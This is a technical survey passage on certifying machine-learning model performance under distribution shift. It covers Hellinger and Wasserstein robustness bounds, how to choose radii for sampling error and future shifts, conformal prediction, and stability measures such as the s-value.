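| 0.1 | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 32.4% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 46.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 74.8% |

For graded losses, the bound can be loose. If the loss is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability and M = 1, the bound at radius 0.1 is 0.146, while the exact worst case is 0.129. Any bound that uses only the mean, the variance and M must be at least 0.146 here, because a loss that equals 1 with probability 1.2% and about 0.089 otherwise has the same mean and variance, and its worst case is 0.146. An evaluator who has recorded the individual losses can get a tighter bound by solving the dual problem for the divergence ball.

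### Allowing for a finite test set

Weber and colleagues centre their ball on P, so their bound depends on the mean and standard deviation of the loss under P. They use upper confidence limits for both, computed from Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a 2009 result by Maurer and Pontil for the standard deviation.

With 10,000 test cases, an observed error rate of 10% and 99% confidence, the upper limits are 11.6% for the mean and 0.333 for the standard deviation. At radius 0.1, the certificate rises from 20.0% to 22.4%. For a pass-or-fail property, an exact binomial limit on the error rate is enough, because the error rate determines the variance. Using only that limit lowers the certificate to about 21%.

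The printed finite-sample formula appears to omit part of the sampling error. At radius zero it gives the observed average loss, which the true average exceeds about half the time. Putting the two confidence limits into the main bound, as above, avoids this problem.

### From ImageNet to restaurant reviews

Weber and colleagues certified an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a data set for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. All certificates hold with 99% confidence. The researchers describe the ImageNet results as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale.

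This is less demanding than it sounds for error rates, because the bound does not depend on the network's size. With unlimited data, a classifier with a 16% error rate has a certificate below 100% at every radius up to 0.77.

Weber and colleagues compared the bound with real errors by generating 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The certificates held, but there was a clear gap between them and the observed error rates. The researchers say this is because random changes rarely hit the worst case and because the Hellinger ball includes many shifts besides changes in the class mix.

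The second reason can matter a great deal. Removing one of ten equally common classes shifts the distribution by a Hellinger distance of 0.23. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the certificate at that radius bounds the error rate at 36%. But removing a class can raise the error rate to at most 11.1%, and only if the classifier made no errors on that class.

The bound was much tighter on a version of MNIST with coloured digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the test set swapped the colours. The classifier learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training distribution and failed on the test one. Weber and colleagues mixed the two distributions in varying proportions. If a classifier always fails on swapped colours, then without sampling error the certificate would equal the actual error rate, because every input added from the test distribution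 is misclassified.

### Comparison with Wasserstein certificates

Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein certificates, one from Sinha and colleagues and one based on the network's slope. The data were two Gaussian clusters in the plane, and the shift moved every point by the same vector. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks got wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed.

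The result depends on how spread out the data are. The clusters had a standard deviation of 1, so moving them by 0.5 gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same move would give a distance of 0.98, and the Hellinger certificate would be useless for a classifier with a 10% error rate. The distance can be even larger for photographs, as in the earlier example of a camera that brightens every image.

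| | Kumar and colleagues | Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Wasserstein, order 1 | Hellinger |
| Model certified | The model with noisy inputs | The model as it is |
| Main requirement | A known bound ψ on the overlap of the noise | A known maximum loss |
| Main cost | Accuracy lost to the noise | A bound that rises steeply with the radius |
| Can labels change? | No | Yes |
| Shifts without a useful certificate | Changes that the chosen distance makes large or infinite | Changes that leave little overlap with P |

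In the earlier winter example, where blurred images become more common, the Hellinger distance is 0.089, and the certificate at that radius exactly equals the new failure rate of 5%. The colour certificate does not apply because no colour change turns a clear image into a blurred one. For a new camera that only alters the colour balance, the colour certificate works well, but the Hellinger distance may be 1.

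The methods can be combined because adding noise to the inputs makes the shifted distribution overlap with P. For Gaussian noise and an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius r, the same coupling argument bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the noisy distributions by 1 − exp(−r²/8σ²). With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and a randomised model that has a 1% error rate, the Hellinger bound certifies an error rate of at most 11.7%, while adding ψ(r) gives 20.7%. If the model's error rate is 10%, the two bounds are almost the same, at 29.2% and 29.7%. The improvement applies only to the order-2 ball, which is smaller than the order-1 ball that ψ covers.

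### Later certificates

Several later papers reuse the Hellinger approach. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) applies it to fairness by splitting the data into subpopulations. *C-RAG* (2024) applies the bound of Weber and colleagues to language models that retrieve documents before answering. Both have the same difficulty with inputs that P never produces.

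For Wasserstein balls, *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) proposes a method for stress-testing black-box models on tabular and image data. The method generates shifted data sets within a chosen radius and measures the model's performance on them, but it does not certify that performance. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove an upper bound over an order-1 ball, but it relies on a slope computed from the model's parameters.

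*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2024) goes further by changing what the ball contains. The setting is a network of clients, such as phones, each with its own private data. A server sends a model to every client and receives only the model's average loss on that client's data. The aim is to certify the model for a different population of clients, for example when a developer tests an app in Hong Kong and releases it in New York.

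If the new clients come from the same population, the bound needs no radius. With 1,000 clients, 500 examples per client and losses between 0 and 1, the share of all clients with an average loss of at least λ is at most the observed share with a loss of at least λ − 0.10, plus 7.3 percentage points. This holds for every λ at once with 95% confidence.

To model a shifted population, Najafi and colleagues place an f-divergence ball around the distribution of clients, so the shift reweights whole clients instead of individual cases. As when chosen attributes are reweighted, the worst case depends on both the overall failure rate and how failures are spread across clients. The server still needs only ordinary average losses, so it can treat the model as a black box.

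A Wasserstein version covers types of client absent from the original population. It requires each client to report the model's worst-case loss over a ball around its own data, and computing that loss means solving the hard maximisation from the previous section.

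## Choosing the radius to cover sampling error

A Wasserstein ball around a sample often has to cover both the gap between the sample and the nominal distribution P and any later change from P to a new distribution. By the triangle inequality, if the sample lies within r of P and the new distribution lies within η of P, then the new distribution lies within r + η of the sample. Collecting more data reduces r but not η, which depends on how conditions change after sampling. The two therefore need separate justifications, and only r can come from statistical theory.

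### Containing the nominal distribution

The most direct approach is to choose r large enough that the ball around the sample contains P with high probability. When it does, the worst-case risk over the ball is at least the risk under P, for every model and every loss at once.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove how large r has to be. For order 1 in three or more dimensions, if the tails of P are light enough,

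> the probability that the sample is x or more away from P ≤ C · exp(−c·n·xᵈ), for x up to 1.

Here d is the dimension, and the constants C and c depend on d and the tails of P. Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted chance of error β gives

> r = (log(C/β) / (c·n))^(1/d),

once n is large enough for this to be at most 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set their radius in this way. In one dimension the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/d.

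| Dimension | Reduction in r from doubling the data | Data needed to halve r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 6.7% | About 1,000 times as much |
| 784 | 0.09% | About 10²³⁶ times as much |

The last row applies to MNIST digits, which have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

No proof can improve the exponent in general. Fournier and Guillin consider a uniform distribution on a cube and divide the cube into about n small cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). A sample of n points leaves a sizeable share of the small cubes empty. Much of the probability in each empty cube must then move a distance comparable to the cube's side to reach any sample point.

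Suppose the 784 pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we have 60,000 images, as in the MNIST training set. Wherever those images lie, the average Euclidean distance from a new image to the nearest one is at least 6.7, so r must be at least 6.7 for the ball to contain the true distribution. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves an image by only 2.8. Another 60,000 images would lower the bound on r by about 0.006.

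Real digits do not fill the cube this way. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) find that on general compact spaces the rate is exactly n^(−1/d) when the distribution itself is d-dimensional. If handwritten digits varied in only ten independent ways, the third row of the table would apply, and halving r would still take a thousand times as much data.

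If P is continuous, a KL ball around the empirical distribution does not contain P, however large the sample is. The ball contains only reweightings of the n sample points, and those points have zero probability under P.

### Covering the error in one risk

A certificate can be valid even if the ball does not contain P. A guarantee about one model concerns its average loss, and the typical error of an average over n samples is the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n, in any dimension. Guo states as a proposition that, at a given confidence level, the smallest radius that gives a valid certificate is never larger than the smallest radius that contains P.

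Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, works out the smaller radius for a KL ball with its arguments reversed. If P has only k possible values, the ball contains P with about 95% probability when its radius is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. Each degree of freedom stands for a probability to estimate. But the certificate needs only one number, the average loss, so Lam uses one degree of freedom. The radius becomes 3.84/(2n), and the earlier formula for small balls gives

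> worst-case risk ≈ mean + 1.96 · standard deviation / √n,

which is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The same radius works for continuous distributions, although the ball then has no chance of containing P.

Lam tested both radii on a newsvendor's expected loss, with 30 observations of demand in each of 1,000 repetitions. With the smaller radius, the range from the best to the worst expected loss in the ball included the true expected loss close to the intended 95% of the time. With the containment radius, the range included it 99.6% of the time when demand had five possible values, and every time when demand had ten or more. For ten possible values, the containment radius is 4.4 times as large as the smaller one, and the margin it adds to the mean is about twice as wide.

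Lam's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. It does not help when the test set contains no failures, because the worst-case failure rate over the ball is then still zero. The radius must also be larger if the same data was used to choose the model, because the bound then has to hold for all the candidates at once.

For Wasserstein balls, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require the ball to contain at least one distribution, not necessarily P, whose best model is also the best model under P. Suppose the model is a single image chosen to minimise the average squared distance to the data. The best choice is the mean image, so the ball only needs to contain a distribution with the same mean as P. Shifting every sample by the error in the sample mean produces such a distribution, and its transport distance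 from the samples is the length of that error. For the 60,000 random images above, this distance is typically about 0.033 if we ignore the limits on pixel values. The radius needed to contain P was 200 times larger.

Profile inference generally gives a radius proportional to 1/√n as the sample size n goes to infinity with the dimension fixed. It produces a confidence region for the parameters of the best model but does not directly bound that model's loss.

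Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a bound on the loss that holds for finite samples. For orders from 1 to 2 and a radius of about 1/√n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, every model in a class satisfies, with high probability,

> risk under P ≤ worst-case risk over the ball around the sample + a remainder of order 1/n.

When the radius is small, the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball exceeds the average loss on the sample by roughly the radius times the variation of the loss. The variation is the largest slope of the loss at order 1 and its root mean square gradient at order 2. Gao shows that the variation also controls the sampling error, so a loss that hardly changes with the input needs only a small margin.

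This requires conditions on P as well as on the loss. Suppose the model fails on 1% of inputs, and these form a cluster at distance 1 from all the others. With 10,000 samples, the observed failure rate is typically off by 0.1 percentage points. An order-1 ball of radius 1/√n = 0.01 can move another 1% of the mass into the failing cluster, which is more than enough to cover that error. An order-2 ball of the same radius can move only 0.01%, so its worst-case failure rate falls below the true rate in about 45% of samples. A loss that rose smoothly between the clusters would cause much the same problem, because its gradient could be zero at every sample.

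### Adding the error to the risk instead

Sinha and colleagues do not use the radius for sampling error at all. They keep it fixed as n grows, centre the ball on P, and add a separate term to the bound:

> worst-case risk around P ≤ γρ + average surrogate loss on the training data + εₙ.

The first two terms are the earlier certificate, with transport penalty γ and budget ρ. The bound holds simultaneously for all values of γ and ρ. It must also hold for every network that training could have produced, because the same data were used to train the network and compute the average.

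The term εₙ therefore depends on a covering number, the smallest number of loss functions such that every network's loss is within a given tolerance of one of them at every input. If a network's loss changes at a limited rate as its parameters change, εₙ grows like the square root of the ratio of parameters to training examples, n. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, that square root is about 4 before multiplying by the constants. Average losses are usually well below 4, which explains the earlier concession by Sinha and colleagues about security-critical uses.

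They turn to test data instead and apply the dual to the test sample. This gives a bound for distributions near that particular sample. A short additional step extends it to distributions near P. If the network and γ were fixed before anyone looked at the held-out data, the surrogate losses are independent draws. When the loss lies between 0 and M, so does the surrogate loss, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − β,

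> worst-case risk around P ≤ γρ + average surrogate loss on held-out data + M·√(log(1/β)/(2n)).

The last term does not depend on the input dimension or the number of parameters. With 10,000 held-out cases, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, it is 0.012. In the earlier example with four groups, the worst-case failure rate over the order-1 ball of radius 0.02 around the test set was at most 8.2%, using γ = 2. If that test set has 10,000 cases, adding the last term gives a bound of 9.4% over the ball of the same radius around P, with 95% confidence. Choosing the best of 100 combinations of network and γ on the same data raises the last term to about 0.019.

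For a finished model, this uses the data much better than enlarging the ball to contain P. The whole radius can cover real changes in the distribution, and a slightly higher bound on the risk accounts for the sampling error. Weber and colleagues do the same for Hellinger balls by putting confidence limits on the mean and standard deviation of the loss. The surrogate losses must still be proven to be upper bounds, which remains the hard part for a neural network.

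### The link with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also handles sampling error, without needing a ball that contains P. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same task, which is to use K calibration scores to find a threshold that a new score exceeds with probability at most δ. The guarantee must hold for all but a share β of possible calibration samples, which is stricter than holding on average over them.

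The simplest conformal method with this guarantee raises the level of the quantile, from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(log(1/β)/(2K)). The Wasserstein method keeps the level at 1 − δ and adds a radius to the quantile itself. The ball has order infinity and must contain the distribution of the scores. Because a score is a single number, the input dimension plays no part, and a sufficient radius is

> r = (1/m) · √(log(2/β)/(2K)),

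where m is the lowest density of the scores anywhere in their range.

With δ = 10%, β = 5%, K = 1,000 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.9. The conformal threshold averages 0.939, while the Wasserstein radius is 0.043 and gives a threshold of about 0.943. These thresholds are close because the density is the same everywhere. If scores were ten times rarer in some part of the range away from the target quantile, the radius would be about 0.43, but the conformal threshold would hardly move because it depends on the density near that quantile.

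The conformal threshold is infinite when there are too few scores. For δ = 1% and β = 5%, a finite threshold requires at least 299 scores if calculated with exact binomial probabilities, and 15,178 with the simpler formula above. 299 is also the number of failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate below 1%. The Wasserstein threshold is always finite but can be just as useless. With a single score from the even spread, the radius is 1.36, which is more than the whole range.

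In practice m is rarely known, so users tune the radius and lose the guarantee. A tuned radius can work well. For exponentially distributed scores and K = 1,000, it gave a threshold 8% above the true one on average, compared with 22% for the simple conformal formula, but the tuning required knowing the true distribution. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default when calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

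### Learned centres and radii

The ball can be centred on a distribution other than the sample. Guo fits a predictive distribution to the data, centres the ball on it, and trains a second model to predict the radius. The certificate is valid as long as the ball contains P with the required probability.

To ensure this, Guo applies conformal prediction to whole tasks instead of single cases. For each calibration task, one measures the true distance from the centre to P and subtracts the predicted radius. One then adds a high quantile of these differences to the predicted radius for a new task. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, its ball contains P with at least the chosen probability, averaged over tasks. This method requires knowing the true distances for the calibration tasks, which is possible in simulations but not for an evaluator with one data set from an unknown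 distribution.

Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks with a target of 95%. Regret is the expected cost beyond that of the best possible order.

| Centre and radius | Balls containing P | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned centre, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned centre, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
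| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The learned radius had already reached the target, so conformal calibration made almost no difference. The learned and calibrated radii were both much smaller than the fixed radius but larger than the bootstrap radius, which comes from resampling the data and fell short of the target. The three methods with a learned centre have the same regret because the radius cannot affect the order here. The earlier formula for piecewise-affine losses adds the radius times the largest slope to the expected loss, and that slope is the same for every order. The higher regret must therefore come from the learned centre.

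Averages over tasks also hid low coverage in some cases. The conformal balls contained P between 84% and 98% of the time, depending on the combination of demand distribution and sample size.

In a second simulation, with investment portfolios, conformal calibration raised the share of balls containing P from 81% to 95%, with no detectable effect on regret. The bootstrap balls never contained P, although Guo could only approximate the distances in this experiment. Their certificates still held in every task, as did those of the other methods. The real market data provided only 12 calibration tasks, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19, so the conformal radius was infinite.

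Guo concludes that calibration can make ambiguity sets more reliable but does not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses held-out data to correct the centre and the transport cost together. The method starts from a model that predicts a full distribution for a single number, such as electricity demand. It then records the percentile of each held-out outcome in the model's predicted distribution. If the predictions are right, these percentiles are spread evenly. If only 80% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90th percentile, that value is really the 80th percentile.

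The method turns these discrepancies, which can vary with the context, into a map that corrects each predicted percentile. Applying the map to every distribution in the ball shifts the centre and stretches or compresses the cost scale. The radius needed to contain P then shrinks towards zero as the estimate of the map improves and the number of simulated scenarios grows. By contrast, refitting a model of the wrong form may leave an error that more data cannot remove.

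In tests on synthetic and power outage data, the method gave lower regret than ordinary Wasserstein balls around either the original or a retrained model. The guarantee assumes a bounded outcome and a known limit on the error in the estimated percentiles. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike conformal guarantees, it is therefore not distribution-free.

Aiming for containment still makes sense when several decisions depend on the same data, because one ball can then serve them all. For this purpose, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the input space into regions and give each its own transport budget, so that the worst case cannot use the whole budget in one region. They compute the budgets so that the set contains the true distribution at a prescribed rate across a given class of distributions. A finite-sample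 guarantee for these sets would need a new analysis, because the Fournier-Guillin bound controls only the total transport cost, not the cost in each region.

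## Choosing the radius to cover a future shift

The rest of the radius, η, must cover the change from the nominal distribution P to the distribution Q on which the model will be used. A sample from P contains no information about the size of this change. Suppose two hospitals draw patients from the same distribution and give an evaluator the same records. Next year one hospital will see similar patients, while the other will merge with a trauma centre. Any rule that computes η from the records gives both hospitals the same value, even though their patient distributions will change by different amounts.

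More data from P does not help in choosing a radius that covers a future shift to Q, and neither would knowing P exactly. Suppose a rule had to return a radius of at least D(Q, P) with 95% probability for every Q. The sample comes from P, so the radius does not depend on Q. The rule would therefore have to return a radius as large as the largest possible distance 95% of the time, and the ball would then contain every distribution.

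A smaller radius therefore needs an assumption that ties the future shift to something people have observed or understand. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, say that choosing the radius in a principled way is a longstanding open problem, and that the radius is often the modelling choice that most affects an evaluation.

### Earlier shifts as a guide

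One such assumption is that the next shift will resemble earlier ones. If an operator has measured k past shifts and the next is exchangeable with them, a radius equal to the largest past distance covers it with probability at least k/(k + 1). Four past shifts give 80%, and a 95% guarantee requires 19. Few operators have that many, and a merger or a new law may make the next shift unlike any earlier one. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that several data sets support only limited conclusions if they are too alike or if nobody can say how they differ. Collecting more can be too expensive or unethical. A lender, for example, cannot make customers change their spending to see how a credit model performs.

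Distributions can shift even when a study is carefully repeated. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analyses the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1, which repeated the same studies at many sites. Prediction intervals computed as if the sites did not differ covered the results less often than they should have. The paper proposes measuring how far the inputs have shifted and using this to bound the unknown shift in how outcomes depend on inputs. This requires inputs from the new site but no outcomes. Intervals based on the bound were reliable in both projects, but the relationship between the two shifts may not hold in other settings, such as medical imaging.

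The radius can also be based on past forecast errors. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a network to predict a radius for each day's share returns. The radius was meant to exceed the forecast error on 90% of days, but did so on only 75.5% of the 515 test days. Guo attributes the gap to a penalty on large radii and to choosing the model partly by its investment results. But coverage was still about 75% without the penalty, so a change in the market may have contributed. In their real-data experiment, Zhou and colleagues also use past data to adjust their radius, with a target of 90%, and call the result an empirical tuning rule.

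An operator with data from before and after a change can try to measure how far the distribution moved, but the distance between the two samples can be a poor estimate. Two sets of photographs usually share no image, so the KL and chi-square divergences between them are infinite. The Wasserstein distance between them is finite but overestimates the true distance on average. In the earlier example with 784 random pixels, two samples of 60,000 images from the same distribution are typically at least 6.7 apart, although the true distance is zero.

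Comparing one number per image, such as the model's score, is much easier, but it gives only a lower bound on the divergence between the images themselves. The half chi-square figure of 0.05 given earlier for the re-collected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images is such a bound, so the true divergences could be far larger. In their regression experiment, Cauchois and colleagues chose a radius of 0.01 because it was roughly the median divergence of the shifts they had created, a value an operator could not have known in advance.

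If the later data have labels, the operator can measure the failure rate on them. The distance is then useful only for the next shift, and only if that shift is no larger.

### Estimating a shift from variation within one data set

Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to choose the radius when only one data set is available. They assume that future data may differ from the whole validation set as much as parts of that set differ from it. If the data come from several subpopulations and the prediction sets cover each one well, they will also cover any new mixture of those subpopulations.

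The method searches for regions of input space where the model performs badly. A region can be a slab, which contains all inputs whose position along some direction v lies between two values, or a half-space, which limits that position on only one side. Each region must contain at least a share δ of the data, and the relationship between inputs and labels within it is unchanged. Searching every direction is intractable when inputs have many features, but finding the worst slab along one direction is fast. The sampling version has four steps.

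1. Draw many directions at random.
2. For each direction and each candidate threshold on the scores, find the region of share at least δ with the lowest coverage.
3. Choose the smallest threshold that keeps this coverage at the target, say 95%, in most directions.
4. Find the radius whose worst-case quantile equals that threshold.

Suppose the worst regions need the 99.14% quantile of the scores to reach 95% coverage. A half chi-square ball of radius 0.1 requires the same threshold, so the estimated radius is 0.1. The prediction sets then keep their 95% coverage under every shift in that ball, including shifts unrelated to the sampled directions.

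A faster version uses half the validation data to find one direction along which the scores tend to rise, either by linear regression or by training a classifier to separate high scores from low ones. It then uses the other half to set the threshold for the worst region along that direction. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the regression version finds the worst direction under strong conditions, which hold, for instance, when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise in the label grows along a single direction.

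The user still chooses δ, and that choice limits the estimated radius. A region with a third of the data is at a half chi-square distance of at most 1 from the full data, so with δ = 1/3 the estimated radius cannot be much above 1. Instead of choosing a distance, the user chooses the smallest group to protect, much like choosing α for unnamed subpopulations.

In a synthetic test with ten inputs, 5,000 directions and δ = 1/3, Cauchois and colleagues moved the mean of one input by two standard deviations. The half chi-square distance between the old and new input distributions is about 27, far outside any ball the method could have chosen. The robust sets still kept their coverage for a fairly wide range of errors in the model, while ordinary conformal sets did not. This is possible because the coverage theorem only requires the distribution of the scores to stay inside the ball.

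The main experiments used new test images for three standard collections. Recht and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets by following the original procedures, but accuracy still fell from the published figures by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the original data, estimated the radius on the other 30% with half-spaces as regions, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

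| New test set | Images | Target coverage | Ordinary conformal sets | Robust sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 | 95% | 88% | Higher with all three methods |
| QMNIST (digits) | 50,000 | 95% | Below target | Higher with all three methods |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 90% | 80% | Higher with all three methods |

Higher coverage alone is weak evidence, since any positive radius enlarges the sets. The robust sets were not much larger than the ordinary ones, and random sampling, regression and classification gave similar results, which is more encouraging. Each method assumes a structure that the real shift probably did not have.

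The theory doesn't explain why variation within the old images should predict the difference between old and new ones. If every validation photograph came from one camera and the model did equally well on all of them, the estimated radius would be close to zero, however different the next camera was. Cauchois and colleagues describe the method as "well-motivated, but still heuristic" and list the right level of robustness as an open question.

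In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) also object that the method has no data for estimating the size of the shift. They instead use labels that arrive after deployment. Their method makes later prediction sets larger each time a set misses the true label, and slightly smaller each time one contains it. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data. They report that the method worked well on the volatility of all 12 stocks they tested. A fixed rule clearly failed on four of these stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis.

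The method needs no radius, but it cannot certify a model before release. It also needs the true label after each prediction and must make errors before it can adapt. With the stock experiment's step size and target miss rate of 10%, the theorem guarantees an observed miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 predictions.

### Limits on a physical parameter

For some shifts, an engineer can say how far a parameter can move. For example, a camera's exposure control might keep brightness within a factor of two of normal. Such limits are easier to defend than an estimated divergence because they are measurable. But each limit covers only its own parameter, so a limit on brightness does not cover rain on the lens.

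*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) lets the user limit the parameters of a shift directly. In its example, two parameters describe how testing rates change in two populations. With no limits on them, the worst-case accuracy was 16%, compared with 75% on the original data. Limiting the parameters to exclude unrealistic changes gives a more plausible worst case, in which testing becomes rarer in both populations.

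The paper recommends looking at the worst shift, tightening the limits if that shift seems unrealistic, and repeating. This uses expert knowledge well, but an evaluator who wants the model to pass could keep excluding the shifts the model fails on. The limits are more convincing if the evaluator sets them before seeing the results, or can justify each one without referring to the model's accuracy.

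### One radius, two very different shifts

A ball whose radius is set from a physical limit can also contain changes that the limit rules out. Suppose a classifier reads speed-limit signs from grey images of 32 × 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Brightening all 1,024 pixels by 0.1 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √1024 = 3.2. Turning the 3 of a "30" sign into an 8 might change 40 pixels by 0.5 each, which moves the image by 0.5 × √40, or about 3.16, so a radius large enough to allow the brightening also allows the altered digit.

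An order-infinity ball large enough to include the brighter images therefore also includes a distribution in which every "30" sign reads "80". If changing a label has infinite transport cost, these altered images keep the label 30, and a classifier that reads every sign perfectly gets all of them wrong. Reducing the radius enough to exclude the altered digits would also exclude the brighter images.

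Divergence balls have a similar problem. Suppose a model fails on exactly the 1% of images that are blurred and does equally well by day and by night.

| Shift | Distance | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 3.2, Euclidean | Unchanged if the model ignores brightness |
| "30" becomes "80", label unchanged | 3.16, Euclidean | From 0 to 100% on "30" signs |
| Daytime images rise from 50% to 64% | 0.041, KL | Stays at 1% |
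| Blurred images rise from 1% to 5% | 0.041, KL | From 1% to 5% |

The KL divergence does not depend on the units of the inputs, but no finite KL radius covers the shift to a new camera that never reproduces an old image. Sorting the images into bins by brightness makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the bins. A Wasserstein radius can cover the new camera, though its meaning depends on the transport cost. Kumar and colleagues measured a colour change by its parameters, which gives a more meaningful cost, but only for shifts that someone has thought to describe.

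### Asking experts

Expert judgement can also put different changes on one scale. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes as input a range for the shift in each numerical feature and the probability that the shift stays within it, both of which can come from experts or past data. The method then assumes the maximum-entropy distribution of shifts, the most spread-out one consistent with these inputs, and counts less likely shifts as larger.

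Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a temperature sensor will drift by at most 2 degrees. Each degree of drift then has a transport cost of log(10)/2, or about 1.15. For a category with three possible values and a 90% chance of staying the same, a change has a cost of log(18), or about 2.89. Changing the category has the same cost as about 2.5 degrees of drift because the method treats the two as equally likely relative to no change.

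This handles the units well, and the paper finds that the models still perform strongly when the estimates are imprecise. But the overall radius is −log θ, and someone still has to choose θ. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a similar calibration and also has a free parameter, λ, which it suggests choosing by methods such as cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation compares parts of the same data set, so it cannot show how far future data will shift.

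### The smallest shift that breaks the requirement

Instead of choosing a radius, an evaluator can fix the limit τ and report the size of the smallest shift that makes the model reach it. We call this size the breaking radius. In the example with four groups of inputs and a limit of 5%, it was 0.004 at Wasserstein order 1. For a pass-or-fail property with a nominal failure rate of 1% and the same limit, it is 0.041 in KL divergence and 0.081 in half chi-square. Li and colleagues' measure α* applies the same idea to subpopulations, using group size instead of distance.

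A certificate gives a lower bound on the breaking radius, because the model provably meets the limit at any radius where the certificate is below τ. A shift that breaks the model gives an upper bound.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, study how easily a shift could overturn a statistical finding. They compute the smallest KL divergence that brings an estimate to zero, the point where its sign changes, and report

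> s = exp(−smallest KL divergence).

An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough, and a value of 0 means no shift in any finite KL ball is enough. The first example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same regression slope and p-value. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the slopes differ greatly in stability.

The s-value can also be calculated for shifts in one variable at a time. For the data set with s = 0.465, it falls to zero when only the distribution of the input can change, so the sign of that slope can change only if the relation between input and outcome changes too. Such results can guide data collection. If the estimated benefit of a job programme in New York is sensitive to participants' ages, a planner in Boston can find out the average age there and reweight the New York data to match.

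*The s-value: Evaluating Stability with Respect to Distributional Shifts* treats an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability as a rule of thumb, but notes that the threshold should generally depend on the expected shift. The rule does not carry over to failure rates. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.51, and to keep its failure rate within 5% under any shift of that size, a model would need a nominal failure rate below about 7 in ten million.

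### Does the breaking radius predict failures?

Namkoong and colleagues apply the same measure to decision systems. They define stability as the smallest KL divergence that raises the average cost R to a threshold y, and compute it as

> stability = sup over λ of λy − log E[exp(λR)].

For an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1, the stability is 0.31 at a threshold of y = 2 and 1.61 at y = 4. High thresholds are harder to assess because they depend on rare, high-cost cases. For costs with tails of this kind, at a threshold of four times the mean, the error of even the best estimator provably shrinks at about n^(−1/4), so halving it takes roughly 16 times as much data. The problem is worse when the test set contains no failures, because the estimated stability is then infinite.

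One experiment used a US health survey to predict whether people on low incomes had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. The researchers trained three models on data from 2015 and allowed shifts in the distribution of ten core variables, including employment and the number of home visits by health workers. They set the threshold at an error rate of 44%, about three times the test error.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability | Performance in later years, up to 2018 |
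|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Remained stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Remained stable |

The measure, unlike the test errors, correctly identified LightGBM as the model that would deteriorate. LightGBM had relied too heavily on home visits, and their distribution changed. But the random forest did about as well as logistic regression in later years, although its stability was much closer to LightGBM's. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

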